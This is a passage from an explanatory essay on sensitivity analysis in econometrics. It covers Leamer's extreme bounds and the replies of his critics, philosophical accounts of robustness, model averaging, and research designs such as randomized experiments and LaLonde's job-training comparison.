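Their main example was about the demand for money, the amount of cash and bank deposits people want to hold. Cash earns no interest, so economists expect people to hold less of it when interest rates rise. Central banks care about the size of this effect because it helps determine how far interest rates move when the supply of money changes.

Cooley and LeRoy (1981), in *Identification and Estimation of Money Demand*, related real money holdings in the United States to two interest rates, national product, inflation, credit card transactions and wealth. They found that the effect of interest rates was fragile and concluded that the negative estimates in earlier studies came more from economists' prior beliefs than from the data. In an early version of their critique, McAleer and Pagan replied that this conclusion came more from a faulty method than from the data.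 With Volker, they proposed starting with a general model, simplifying it, and testing the result rigorously.

Leamer answered the same year that this was one ad hoc path through many possible models. Cooley and LeRoy published their own four-page reply in June 1986.

Leamer and his critics agreed that economists described their specification searches badly. They disagreed about whether a researcher could justify a single model by searching carefully and describing the search. Leamer thought other reasonable searches would lead to different models, while his critics thought good tests would eliminate most of the alternatives, so a range of estimates covering all of them was misleading.

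### Do the bounds add anything to an F-statistic?

McAleer and Pagan showed that the bounds depend on the data through the F-statistic for dropping the doubtful variables, and concluded that they were no advance on traditional methods. Breusch's formula makes the connection easy to see. The expression in its square brackets equals se² × R², where se is the standard error of the focus coefficient in the full regression. R measures how well the doubtful variables predict the focus variable after removing the influence of any other free variables. The distance between the bounds is therefore

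width = se × R × √(q × F)

where q is the number of doubtful variables. On the farm with 100 plots and an error variance of 1, se is 0.141, R is 0.707 and F is 100, which gives a width of 1.41.

The formula also limits when a result can be fragile. The full regression's estimate always lies within the bounds, so they can reach zero only if their width is at least as large as that estimate. Dividing both by the standard error shows that R × √(q × F) must be at least as large as the t-statistic. Suppose a coefficient has a t-statistic of 3 and there are two doubtful variables. R cannot exceed 1, so F must be at least 4.5, and an ordinary test on 100 observations would reject dropping both variables. A critic can fairly say that the researcher should keep them and ignore the range.

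But with ten doubtful variables, F would need to be only 0.9, so the result could be fragile even though the test gives no reason to keep those variables.

The F-statistic also tests whether sun affects yields, while the bounds show whether the estimated effect of fertilizer depends on how the farmer treats sun in the analysis. In a large randomized experiment, F could be very large and the range between the bounds would still be close to a single point.

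The critics are right that the bounds contain no information beyond ordinary regression output. The same is true of a t-statistic, which economists still find useful. Leamer himself later used a test of the doubtful variables to help decide whether a prior mattered enough to measure carefully. He combined it with a test of whether dropping those variables biased the estimate of interest, and said other features of the data mattered too.

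### Who decides which variables are doubtful?

McAleer and Pagan thought that sorting variables into free and doubtful was arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting Leamer wanted to replace. Leamer's own study of executions gives this view some support, since moving only one variable, time served for murder, from free to doubtful made the sign of the estimated effect fragile.

A dishonest researcher could exploit the choice of which variables to treat as free and which as doubtful. Leamer's murder regression has thirteen variables besides the chance of execution, and each could go in either group, which gives 8,192 ways to sort them. Someone who wanted a robust result could try many of these and report only one. That would be a specification search in which each trial produces a pair of bounds instead of an estimate.

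The choice of zero as the centre of the prior can matter just as much. Ericsson notes that McAleer, Pagan and Volker also raised this problem. Calling both morning and afternoon sun doubtful centres the priors for their effects on zero, which misrepresents a farmer who already expects morning sun to help his crop and afternoon sun to scorch it. If he centres those priors on 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the range for fertilizer shrinks from between −0.21 and 1.21 to between 0.15 and 0.85, and the sign becomes robust.

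Leamer's defence is that researchers sort the variables in public, so readers can object to the list of doubtful ones. A single regression doesn't show readers what the author would have done with a different result. Leamer also reported five lists for the murder data, which is harder to manipulate than one. This defence works best if the researcher publishes the lists before seeing the data, or reports enough of them to cover the opinions readers hold.

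The objection applies to every sensitivity analysis, because someone has to choose the alternatives. Refined bounds and model averages depend on the same lists.

### Extremes that nobody would propose

McAleer, Pagan and Volker also complained that the bounds come from highly arbitrary restrictions that tie a model's coefficients to one another. In the farm example, the lowest estimate comes from the restriction that afternoon sun helps the crop about a sixth as much as morning sun does, whereas in the full regression afternoon sun harms the crop. With 100 plots and an error variance of 1, the F-statistic for this restriction is about 100, and the 5 percent critical value is about 3.9.

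Ericsson gives a real example from a model of British money demand that he built with Hendry, using 100 quarters of data from 1964 to 1989. The model explains growth in money holdings. Dropping the interest rate reverses the sign of the coefficient on the previous quarter's growth in money holdings relative to spending, so extreme bounds analysis would call that coefficient fragile. But the data strongly reject dropping the interest rate, with an F-statistic of 109.5. Ericsson argues that this kind of fragility is not a concern, because the regression without the interest rate suffers from omitted-variable bias and the full model explains why that regression gives a different estimate.

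This is a strong objection to the original bounds, including those in Leamer's table on executions. Limiting the search to specifications that fit nearly as well as the full regression largely answers the objection, and Leamer and Leonard had proposed such a limit two years before the critique. Ericsson describes a 2006 refinement by Edwards, Sams and Yang that also requires the specifications to pass several diagnostic tests.

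### The bounds have standard errors too

The upper and lower bounds are estimates from a sample, so another sample would give different ones. McAleer and Veall (1989) measured this variation in the 1950 murder data with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original observations, with repetition, and recalculates the bounds for each. Some of the bounds had standard errors large enough that McAleer and Veall advised caution about the claims of fragility.

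The right winger's upper bound was −0.86 murders per execution, and the eye-for-an-eye researcher's was 1.91. But the full regression had a standard error of 7.2 murders, so a different sample could easily have put either bound on the other side of zero.

In 1990 Lonnie Magee published a formula for the standard errors of the bounds in large samples, which Ericsson reproduces. For the farm with 100 plots and an error variance of 1, each bound has a standard error of about 0.12. The lower bound of −0.21 is less than two standard errors below zero, so the farmer can't be confident that the sign would still be fragile if he had unlimited data.

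Sampling error also tends to make the range too wide. If the doubtful variables have no effect, F is still typically around 1, and the width is about se × R × √q. Suppose a large survey has 100 irrelevant controls and R is 0.8. The range then typically extends about four standard errors on either side of its centre, so a coefficient with a t-statistic of 3 would usually look fragile.

Reporting standard errors for the bounds deals with much of this problem, and a larger sample reduces it. Levine and Renelt's rule of widening the bounds by two standard errors at each end makes a researcher less likely to call a result robust by mistake, but more likely to call it fragile by mistake.

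### Controls that change the question

Some variables belong in every regression because everyone agrees that they are confounders. If the farmer leaves out light, he gets an estimate he already knows is biased, and he learns nothing about what to believe by including that estimate in the range. He can avoid this by making light a free variable.

Other variables should stay out because they are effects of the cause under study. Suppose the farmer assigns fertilizer at random and measures each plot's leaf area in midsummer. Fertilizer makes leaves grow, and so does good soil, which he hasn't measured:

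leaf area = 1 × fertilizer + 1 × soil

Fertilizer, leaves and soil all affect the yield:

yield = 0.5 × fertilizer + 1 × leaf area + 1 × soil + error

An extra unit of fertilizer adds 0.5 to the yield directly and another 1 through the leaves, so its total effect is 1.5. Because the farmer assigned the fertilizer at random, a regression of yield on fertilizer alone correctly estimates this total effect.

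If he adds leaf area as a control, the estimate becomes −0.5. When two plots have equal leaf area but one received more fertilizer, that plot must have poorer soil, so the regression attributes the effect of the poorer soil to fertilizer. The direct effect of fertilizer is 0.5, so −0.5 is wrong even as an estimate of that effect.

If leaf area is treated as a doubtful variable, extreme bounds analysis gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5, and the result counts as fragile. But only the estimate that omits leaf area correctly measures the effect of fertilizer. The estimate that controls for leaf area describes how yields differ among plots that happen to have equal leaf area, so the two estimates don't represent a reasonable disagreement about fertilizer's effect.

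Limiting the bounds to regressions that fit well makes the problem worse in this example. If fertilizer, soil and the error each have a variance of 1, the regression has an R² of 0.31 without leaf area and 0.86 with it. Granger and Uhlig's rule with a 90 percent threshold would therefore discard the correct estimate and keep −0.5.

The money demand equation may have a similar problem. When interest rates rise, people might pay by credit card more often to hold less cash. A regression that holds credit card transactions constant would then miss part of the effect of interest rates. Higher rates also reduce the value of bonds, so holding wealth constant may remove another part. If so, estimates vary between specifications partly because they measure different effects of interest rates, and no statistical rule can determine which effect the economist meant to estimate.

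Leamer's method can handle variables of this kind only if the analyst recognizes them and leaves them off both lists, which requires a theory of what causes what. Any other procedure that varies the controls, including model averaging, also requires such a theory.

### Diagnostic tests and their limits

McAleer, Pagan and Volker recommended a form of general-to-specific modelling instead. Its final stage relies on diagnostic tests of the model's assumptions, such as whether the errors are correlated and the coefficients are stable. *General-to-specific Modeling* (Campos, Ericsson and Hendry, 2005) surveys the literature on this approach.

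These tests can find problems that extreme bounds miss. Suppose a change in banking rules halves the effect of interest rates on money holdings midway through the sample. Every choice of controls might give roughly the same estimate, an average of the effects in the two periods, so the bounds would be narrow. A test that compared the two periods would probably reveal the change.

Spanos (2015) argues more generally that the sensitivity of estimates is a poor guide to whether a model is adequate. He would judge how much a statistical fault matters by comparing a test's stated error rate with its actual one. A test that is supposed to have a 5 percent false positive rate but actually has a 40 percent rate gives unreliable results, even if the estimate hardly moves when the controls change.

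Leamer made his fullest case against relying on diagnostics in 1989, when he pointed out that most of them trigger a predictable response. An economist whose model fails a test for correlated errors, for example, usually applies the standard correction and continues. The test and correction together form one complicated estimation method, but economists usually calculate the final standard errors without accounting for the test. Leamer thought researchers should either work out how the whole procedure performs in repeated samples or identify the prior that would justify it.

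The number of tests also bothered Leamer. He described a 1987 study of American money demand by Baba, Hendry and Starr that applied three tests for related errors, several for stable coefficients, and at least four others to one equation. If a researcher runs ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, a good model has a 40 percent chance of failing at least one. If he keeps revising the model until it passes them all, the final results show mainly that he kept revising. "There are too many diagnostics" was the fifth complaint on a list Leamer published in 1988, which Klein (2006) reprints in *Re: Robustness*. In 1985 he had joked that Hendry's approach seemed to combine backward and forward stepwise regression, "better known as unwise".

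Leamer also objected to encompassing tests, which Hendry and his colleagues used to compare rival models. Such a test combines two models into a larger one and checks whether either does about as well as the combination. He argued that the result is irrelevant to the choice between the original two. If the first is three times as probable as the second, and a third model then takes half the total probability, the first two fall to 37.5 and 12.5 percent, and the first is still three times as probable. This is correct, but an economist may also want to know whether both models are bad. Leamer accepted that the tests could help answer that, although he did not know how to choose the significance level.

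The British money demand model illustrates both sides' arguments. According to Ericsson, it developed from an equation that Hendry published in 1979 after finding faults in earlier models. Later researchers simplified the equation and changed how the interest rate entered. When bank accounts began to pay interest in the 1980s, the researchers also subtracted that interest from the rate. The resulting model passed a wide range of tests, with only slight signs of problems with seasonal patterns. Its interest rate coefficient is −0.63, with a standard error of 0.06.

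This is better evidence than a single search through one dataset, because much of the data did not exist when Hendry built the 1979 version. But the revisions were also made in response to the new data, and the reported standard error does not account for them. A precise estimate for Britain also does not settle what Cooley and LeRoy could have learned from American data.

Simulation can answer part of Leamer's complaint because it shows how a whole search performs when the truth is known. Hoover and Perez simulated growth regressions, and their general-to-specific search found far more of the true variables than Levine and Renelt's bounds did. In the simulations in Pluemper and Traunmueller's *The Sensitivity of Sensitivity Analysis* (2020), extreme bounds and Bayesian model averaging gave fewer false positives than other methods. That is an advantage, although a method that rejects nearly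 every variable also gives few false positives. Their results also depended heavily on the definition of robustness.

The two approaches sometimes agree on real data. *Specification and sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (2002) compared extreme bounds with direct tests of rival growth models. Extreme bounds had found few control variables robust, and two of them, the variability of inflation and of domestic credit over time, also appeared in the models that passed the tests.

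Neither approach would have shown the farmer that he should leave out leaf area. The regression that gives −0.5 has independent errors with equal variance and the same coefficients across the farm, so it would pass the usual diagnostic tests about as often as a correct model does. An encompassing test would also favor it over the regression without leaf area, even though the latter gives the right answer.

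## Does surviving a change of assumptions make a conclusion more likely to be true?

In the leaf-area example, the wrong estimate passes the usual tests and the right one looks fragile. Leamer claimed that nobody should believe a fragile inference. Readers of a paper full of robustness checks often conclude that a robust inference is true, which Leamer did not claim.

The two claims are separate, but probability links them. Suppose a true conclusion has a chance t of surviving a certain sensitivity analysis, and a false one has a chance f. By Bayes's rule,

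odds after survival = odds before × t/f

odds after failure = odds before × (1 − t)/(1 − f)

If t is larger than f, survival raises the odds that a conclusion is true and failure lowers them. Anyone who treats fragility as evidence against a conclusion must therefore treat robustness as evidence for it, but one can be much stronger evidence than the other. If 95 percent of true conclusions and 80 percent of false ones survive a mild test, survival raises the odds by less than a fifth, while failure cuts them to a quarter of what they were.

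Passing a severe test, by contrast, raises the odds that a variable belongs in the equation much more than failing it lowers them. In Hoover and Perez's simulations with seven true variables, Levine and Renelt's test accepted 0.2 percent of the false variables and at most 13 percent of the true ones. Passing therefore multiplied the odds by up to 65, while failing lowered them by about an eighth at most. *How Reliable Are Sensitivity Analyses?*, a summary of another set of simulations, reports that a variable with a strong influence on the outcome is more likely to be correctly identified as robust. Failure is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

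With real data nobody knows t or f, and some critics doubt that t is larger than f at all.

### Ericsson's four propositions

Ericsson argues that the result of an extreme bounds analysis does not show whether the models tried included the true model, by which he means the data-generating process, the mechanism that produced the data. In four propositions, one for each combination, he states that a result can be robust or fragile whether or not the true model was among those tried.

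He proves them with four examples, which are restated in the table in terms of the farm. Fertilizer is the focus variable, with a true effect of 1, and afternoon sun is the doubtful variable. Nobody has measured soil, so no regression includes it. Fertilizer and sun have a correlation of 0.5 in the last two rows and are uncorrelated in the other rows.

| Effect of sun | Effect of soil | True model tried? | Fertilizer estimate with sun | Fertilizer estimate without sun | Verdict |
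|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 | Robust |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 1 | Robust |
| −3 | 0 | Yes | 1 | −0.5 | Fragile |
| −3 | 1 | No | 1 | −0.5 | Fragile |

The third example is the most awkward for Leamer. All the variables and the error have a variance of 1. Sun explains 0.25 of the variance of fertilizer and leaves 0.75, so with 100 plots the standard error in the full regression is the square root of 1/(100 × 0.75), or about 0.12. The estimate is 1 on average, and the t-statistic is typically above eight. Leaving sun out adds a bias of 0.5 × (−3), which moves the average estimate to −0.5. With only one doubtful variable, these two estimates are the bounds. The farmer has the right equation and a precise estimate, yet his result is fragile by Leamer's method, and would still be fragile with more plots.

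Leamer and Leonard's restriction to well-fitting coefficients would change this result. Dropping sun makes the fit much worse, with an F-statistic of about 675, so the restricted range runs only from about 0.9 to 1.0.

The second example becomes worrying if soil is correlated with fertilizer. Suppose the unmeasured feature of the soil lowers yields by 3 and has a correlation of 0.5 with fertilizer, while sun has no effect on yields and is unrelated to soil or fertilizer. Both regressions then give about −0.5, so the result is robust but has the wrong sign.

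Ericsson concludes that robustness gives no information about whether the true model is on the list, but his examples can't establish that. They prove that a result can be robust or fragile whether or not the list includes the true model, but not how often each of these four combinations occurs. A disease test can likewise be informative even though both sick and healthy people can test positive.

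If the true model is among the models tried and every one of them gives a positive effect, the effect is positive, apart from sampling error. According to *When should meta-regressions be robust?*, both Aldrich (2006), in *When are inferences too fragile to be believed?*, and the philosopher James Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, argue that the true functional form must be among the specifications, because a misspecified model gives biased estimates however precise they are. But an economist who knew that the true form was among them would already have most of the knowledge that Leamer thought economists could not have.

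### Explaining another model's results

Ericsson prefers to judge a model by encompassing, its ability to account for the results of other models. In the third example, a farmer with the full regression can predict that a neighbour who ignores sun will find a fertilizer coefficient of 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. The neighbour, who thinks that only fertilizer matters, would predict that adding sun to the regression gives coefficients of −0.5 for fertilizer and 0 for sun, but it actually gives 1 and −3. Only the full regression accounts for both results, so the change of sign is no reason to doubt it.

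The farmer's half of this tests nothing, because the omitted-variable formula is an algebraic identity. A regression always reproduces the estimates of any smaller regression on the same data, even when the larger regression is the wrong one to use. With leaf area included, the estimate is −0.5 for fertilizer and 2 for leaf area. Leaf area rises by 1 with each unit of fertilizer, so the wrong regression still reproduces the correct total effect, −0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5. The neighbour's failed prediction is a test, and it amounts to the ordinary F-test for dropping sun.

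Encompassing is more demanding when neither model contains the other. Suppose the farmer explains yields with fertilizer and sun, and the neighbour explains them with fertilizer and rainfall. If the farmer is right, rainfall appears to help only because the rainy plots get less of the scorching sun, and he can calculate how large the neighbour's rainfall coefficient should be. If the neighbour's estimate is much larger, the farmer's model is missing something.

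Ericsson also wants a model to keep working in other periods and under other policies. The coefficients in the British money demand model stayed roughly constant while government policy changed how inflation and interest rates behaved. This is better evidence than stability across a list of controls, because an omitted variable would probably have been related to interest rates differently under each policy, and the coefficients would have changed.

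### Independent lies

Biologists faced this question with models they knew to be false. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, traces the philosophical debate to the population biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Levins recommended treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, those results probably do not depend on the simplifications.

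The standard example is the Volterra principle, according to which a poison that kills both predators and prey leaves more prey and fewer predators. In the simplest model, prey multiply at a rate r, and each predator kills them at a rate a. Predators multiply at a rate b for each available prey animal and die at a rate m. The two populations balance when

prey = m/b and predators = r/a

A poison that kills both species at a rate d changes the balance to

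prey = (m + d)/b and predators = (r − d)/a

Nobody believes the details. The prey in this model cannot hide, for example. But the principle also follows from models with other simplifications.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized this reasoning in 1993. They granted that if one of the models is true, anything they all imply is also true. But usually every model is false or nobody knows whether any is true, and the agreement may reflect something the models share rather than something about the world. They also pointed out that models built around a common assumption are not independent.

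Michael Weisberg's reply, *Robustness Analysis* (2006), defends what he calls robust theorems, which have the form "if a system has this structure, then, other things equal, it will behave in this way." Agreement among models supports the link between structure and behaviour, but we need data to tell whether a real lake or forest has that structure.

*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni 2010) defends theoretical economics in a similar way. Its example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. Krugman made the "iceberg" assumption that a fraction of every shipment melts away in transit, so he didn't have to model a transport industry. Later economists replaced this with linear transport costs and also changed the assumptions about consumers' preferences. Industry still clustered when transport was cheap, economies of scale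 were large and firms had market power. The new assumptions were no more realistic, but they were false in a different way, so the iceberg assumption was probably not responsible for the result.

Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) point out in *Robustness analysis* that, in modelling generally, it can also be informative when a result does not survive a change of assumptions. When economists added a cost of transporting farm products to models like Krugman's, a high enough cost kept industry dispersed, so they had found another force that affects where firms locate.

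These arguments give little support to Leamer's sensitivity analysis. Woodward distinguishes several kinds of robustness, including that of a theoretical derivation and that of an inference from data, and warns that an argument for one kind may not support another. Kuorikoski and colleagues defend only the robustness of derivations, and they agree with Hoover and Perez that the estimates from a true regression may change when variables are added or removed. Theorists assume iceberg transport costs for convenience, so replacing that assumption should not change the conclusion, whereas sunlight affects crops, so leaving it out of a regression should change the estimates.

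Even for theoretical models, the support is modest. In a more recent paper, Lehtinen argues that robustness confirms a theorem only indirectly and does not give it a high absolute probability.

### How independent are the errors?

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave a simple reason to want independent methods. If three methods each have a 30 percent chance of misleading a researcher, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three mislead him is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance is still 30 percent.

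Leamer reached a similar conclusion about misspecification uncertainty, M, in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*. If two studies have independent biases, each with a variance of M, the bias of their average has a variance of M/2. More generally, if there are n studies and any two of their biases have a correlation of c, then

variance of the average bias = M × [1 + (n − 1) × c]/n

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging two studies reduces M by only 10 percent. Averaging a thousand reduces it by 20 percent, and adding more studies will not reduce it noticeably further.

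Correlated biases are a serious problem for anyone who judges a conclusion by how many specifications support it. Suppose a thousand regressions estimate the effect of fertilizer on crop yield using the same plots. They are all affected by the same unmeasured differences in soil, the same errors in recording fertilizer, and the farmer's reasons for fertilizing some plots more than others. Their biases are likely to be highly correlated, so their agreement provides little more evidence than a single regression would.

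Leamer therefore wanted economists to look for different kinds of evidence. The best example he knew was Milton Friedman's work on the permanent income hypothesis, which says that people base their spending on their long-run income. He found other examples "hard to come by". His example of diet and heart disease comes close, since there is no obvious reason for the pig studies and the comparison of Japan with America to be biased in the same direction.

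### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong requirement, because some of the best cases in science don't meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other plants and then powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion every time. His experiments shared most of their equipment and procedures, so a flaw in one would have cast doubt on the others.

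The tests were convincing anyway because each ruled out a rival explanation. If the pollen moved because it was alive, ground stone should have stayed still, but it moved too. On Schupbach's account, getting the same result from a new test supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicted that result and a rival not yet ruled out predicted a different one. By the early twentieth century, the best remaining explanation was Einstein's, that invisible molecules in the water were hitting the particles.

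Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account of Brown's experiments but doubts that it covers agreement among theoretical models. Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment will eradicate the disease. The treatment's real effectiveness can explain these predictions only if the models are good enough to detect it. Harris argues that the account fails when the models make incompatible assumptions about the disease, as they often do.

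Regressions are closer to Brown's experiments in this respect, since they use real data, such as crop yields from a farm. Leamer opens his 1983 article with a farmer who finds that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and credits the droppings. Another farmer looks at the same data and credits the shade. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 50 percent to droppings, 30 percent to shade, and 20 percent to wormy soil that attracts birds. A thousand regressions that control for rainfall and temperature in different ways will not change these probabilities, because all three explanations predict that the difference in yields will appear in all of them.

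If crops also grow better along a sunny fence where birds perch, shade is no longer a good explanation, and the probability that droppings are the cause rises to 50/70, or 71 percent. More sunny fences would not raise it further, but putting up perches at random places would test the soil explanation. A robustness check is worth running if someone can name a rival explanation it might eliminate. Surviving a long list of controls can be weak evidence because most of them may test explanations that nobody found plausible, while the plausible one involves a variable missing from the data.

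### When fragility is harmless

The same reasoning applies when a conclusion does not survive a change of assumptions. *When should meta-regressions be robust?* examines four reviews that combined many estimates of how alcohol consumption responds to price. For beer, their averages imply that a 10 percent rise in price reduces consumption by 2.6 to 4.6 percent. One review concluded that taxes are an effective way to reduce drinking, and another disagreed.

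Much of the variation comes from differences in who and what was studied. Women respond to prices more than men do, and young adults more than older ones. Studies of single brands find large responses because drinkers can switch to another beer. An estimate that did not change between these groups and measures would be suspicious. But a 2012 study found that, in the most commonly used price data, some plausible specifications gave no response to price and others gave an extremely large one, which is a good reason to distrust those data.

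The paper proposes asking which failures of robustness would make a reader distrust the result. It also notes that a correct regression usually keeps roughly the same estimates when an analyst adds irrelevant variables, but not when he removes relevant ones. A change in the estimate is therefore more worrying after adding a variable than after removing one, unless the added variable is an effect of the treatment, like leaf area. If one method is known to be better than another, disagreement between them does not matter.

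A researcher who has a good explanation for why a conclusion is fragile may still believe it. Leamer's rule is most persuasive when two specifications disagree and nobody can say which is better.

### Whether to take an umbrella

Suppose someone takes an umbrella if the chance of rain is at least 10 percent, and two equally good models put the chance at 5 percent and 15 percent. In 2010, Leamer proposed a three-valued logic for such cases. The possible answers are yes, no and "I don't know", and here the answer is "I don't know".

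He traced the idea to John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, who both published books on the subject in 1921. Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Keynes argued that some probabilities cannot be expressed as numbers. He too used the example of an umbrella. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, there may be no rational way to weigh one against the other.

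In modern terms, Leamer keeps a set of prior distributions and gives a definite answer only when all of them lead to the same decision. The opposing Bayesian view is that a person should give each model a probability, average them and act. If the wetter model has a probability of w, the average chance of rain is

5 + 10w percent

so the person should take the umbrella if w is at least one half.

Leamer objects that the answer now depends entirely on w. It is yes when w is 0.51 and no when w is 0.49, but the models are equally good and nobody can defend choosing one value over the other. Readers who see only the average don't learn that the models disagree, which is what they most need to know.

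A Bayesian can reply that a choice matters least when it is close. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 10, so the break-even chance of rain is 10 percent. When w is near one half, the two choices have almost the same expected loss, so a small error in w does little harm. The person also has to either carry the umbrella or leave it, just as the farmer has to choose a dose of fertilizer.

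Requiring every model to agree can also mean missing a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet pays $1 if it stays dry and loses $9 if it rains. Another pays $10 if it rains and loses 90 cents if it stays dry. Each has a negative expected value under one of the two models, so someone who requires agreement and considers the bets one at a time would refuse both. Together they guarantee a profit of at least 10 cents. Anyone with a single probability of rain would accept at least one of them. A defender of sets of models can answer that the pair is profitable under both models, and that a sensible person would notice this.

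Averaging works well when the data can distinguish between the models. In Ericsson's third example, the weights that Sala-i-Martin and colleagues used for growth models would favour the full regression by a factor of more than 10⁴³, so the average would be almost exactly 1, the true effect. Ericsson still objects to averaging in general, citing work by Hendry and Reade, who found that the usual rules give too much weight to bad models. If the true model combines variables from several listed models but is not itself listed, averaging gives it no weight, and the same omission would affect Leamer's set.

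The sides come closest to agreeing on whether to look for more evidence. With equal weights on the two forecasts, the expected loss is 1 with or without the umbrella. Someone who could first learn which model was right would carry it only in the wetter case. His expected loss would be 0.5 in the drier case and 1 in the wetter one, averaging 0.75, so the information would be worth a quarter of the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. If both models had put the chance of rain at 10 percent, the information would be worth nothing. A Bayesian who keeps the two forecasts can calculate this value, but a reader who sees only the average of 10 percent cannot.

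## Does a better research design remove the need for sensitivity analysis?

In 2010 Angrist and Pischke agreed with Leamer's diagnosis but argued that his remedy, sensitivity analysis, had helped only a little. They thought research on wages, schools and poverty had become much more believable since 1983, mainly because economists had looked for experiments. Leamer had recommended an experiment on diet and heart disease, but his advice to economists was mainly about how to report the regressions they already had.

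Angrist and Pischke again used Ehrlich's study of executions as their example. His critics rarely asked why the risk of execution had changed. Even if his result had survived every change of sample and functional form, it would not have satisfied Angrist and Pischke, because all the regressions would share the same bias if executions fell for reasons that also affected murder.

### Where the variation comes from

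A research design here means an account of why some people got the treatment and others did not. The most convincing account is that treatment was assigned at random. For example, Tennessee randomly assigned more than 10,000 pupils to classes of different sizes, and those in smaller classes learned more, although many earlier regressions had suggested the opposite.

When nobody has run an experiment, economists look for an instrumental variable, which is close to random, affects the treatment, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Angrist used the Vietnam draft lottery, in which the army called up men with low numbers first, to estimate how military service affected earnings. Suppose that men with low numbers later earn on average $400 a year less than other men and are 16 percentage points more likely to have served. If the number affects earnings only through military service,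 serving lowers a man's earnings by $400/0.16, or $2,500 a year.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Donohue and Wolfers used it to compare homicide rates in the United States and Canada. The two rates moved roughly in parallel while American death penalty policy changed sharply, so those changes probably had no large effect. A small effect would be hard to distinguish from the yearly fluctuations.

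A fourth design, regression discontinuity, compares cases on either side of a cutoff. Israeli schools cap classes at 40, so a year group of 41 is usually split into two small classes, while one of 39 stays in a single class. Angrist and Lavy found that test scores rose where class sizes dropped.

Each design can fail in particular ways, so the researcher knows what to check. Chile has a similar rule that caps classes at 45 students, but there the families on either side of the cutoff differ, probably because wealthier parents choose schools with enrollment just above it. A comparison of family backgrounds reveals the problem. Angrist and Pischke preferred such checks to Sala-i-Martin's millions of growth regressions because they saw no reason to think that three arbitrarily chosen controls would isolate a causal effect.

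A good design also leaves fewer specifications to argue about. The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview* points out that a randomized trial needs no control variables.

### A job-training program with a known answer

Angrist and Pischke trace much of the movement to LaLonde's (1986) *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, which tested non-experimental methods. LaLonde used a training program that had randomly offered up to a year of supervised work to people with very poor job prospects. He kept the men who got the training, replaced the randomized control group with men from national surveys, and checked whether the usual econometric methods would have reproduced the experiment's estimate.

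*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reproduces his results. The table gives some of the estimated effects on men's 1978 earnings, in 1982 dollars.

| Comparison group | Simple difference | Difference-in-differences | All available controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized controls | $886 | $847 | $662 |
| Household heads in an income survey | −$15,578 | $425 | −$1,228 |
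| Men in a population survey | −$8,870 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| Poor men from the population survey who were out of work | −$1,300 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

LaLonde's seven regression methods gave estimated gains of $662 to $897 with the randomized controls, but anything from a large loss to about twice the true gain with the surveys. The men in the surveys had earned $14,000 to $19,000 in 1975, compared with about $3,000 for the trainees, so their earnings were a poor guide to what the trainees would have earned without the program.

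The third row shows how difference-in-differences went wrong. The trainees earned $10,585 less than the surveyed men in 1975 and $8,870 less in 1978, so the gap narrowed by about $1,715. But the randomized controls, who got no training, gained $2,063 over those years while the surveyed men gained $1,196, so about $867 of the narrowing would have happened without the training. In the last row the error goes the other way, because LaLonde had picked men who were poor and out of work, and their earnings recovered by $4,548.

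LaLonde also found that tests of fit were little help in choosing among the methods. Heckman and Hotz replied in 1989 that specification tests could at least rule out the worst methods. According to Imbens and Xu, many methods still remained that fit reasonably well and relied on different assumptions.

These results support Leamer as well as his critics. Anyone who reported every row of the table except the first would have had to conclude, correctly, that the effect of training was fragile. But only the experiment could show that the program raised earnings by several hundred dollars.

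### Ten methods that agree

Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data with ten estimators, most of them newer than LaLonde's study. They also discarded people who had no close counterpart in the other group. When a regression compares very different people, its result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the line between them. Discarding these people addresses that problem, which LaLonde had noticed but could treat only roughly.

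They worked mainly with a subset of 185 trainees whose earlier earnings were available. The experimental estimate for this subset is $1,794. With controls from the population survey, every method that adjusted for the men's characteristics gave a positive effect, and several came close to the experimental estimate. After they discarded the poor matches, the estimates moved closer together, around a new experimental figure of $1,911.

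The other survey gave a less encouraging result. After the same trimming, the experimental estimate was $306 and all the non-experimental estimates were negative, although the samples were too small for the differences to be statistically significant. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern methods also gave fairly similar estimates, most of them negative. A researcher without the experiment could have called the result robust and concluded that training reduced earnings.

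All ten methods assume that, among men with the same recorded characteristics, who got the training was as good as random. If that is false, all ten can be wrong at once. Imbens and Xu checked the assumption with a placebo test, estimating the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began, when the true effect had to be zero. The experimental data gave an estimate near zero, but every method using survey controls gave a large negative one. The survey that had produced the right answer for 1978 also failed this test, so its success was probably partly luck.

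By contrast, a study of Massachusetts lottery players passed the placebo test. Its data included six years of earnings from before the players won, which probably captured most of the relevant differences between winners of large and small prizes. The test is itself a kind of sensitivity analysis, but it can detect a bias that all the specifications share.

### Leamer's reply

Leamer answered Angrist and Pischke in *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia* (2010). Asymptopia is his name for a land of unlimited data where every estimate converges on the truth. Economists keep travelling towards it but, like Tantalus reaching for water, never arrive. Leamer agreed that real and natural experiments could be extremely helpful but thought his critics had oversold them.

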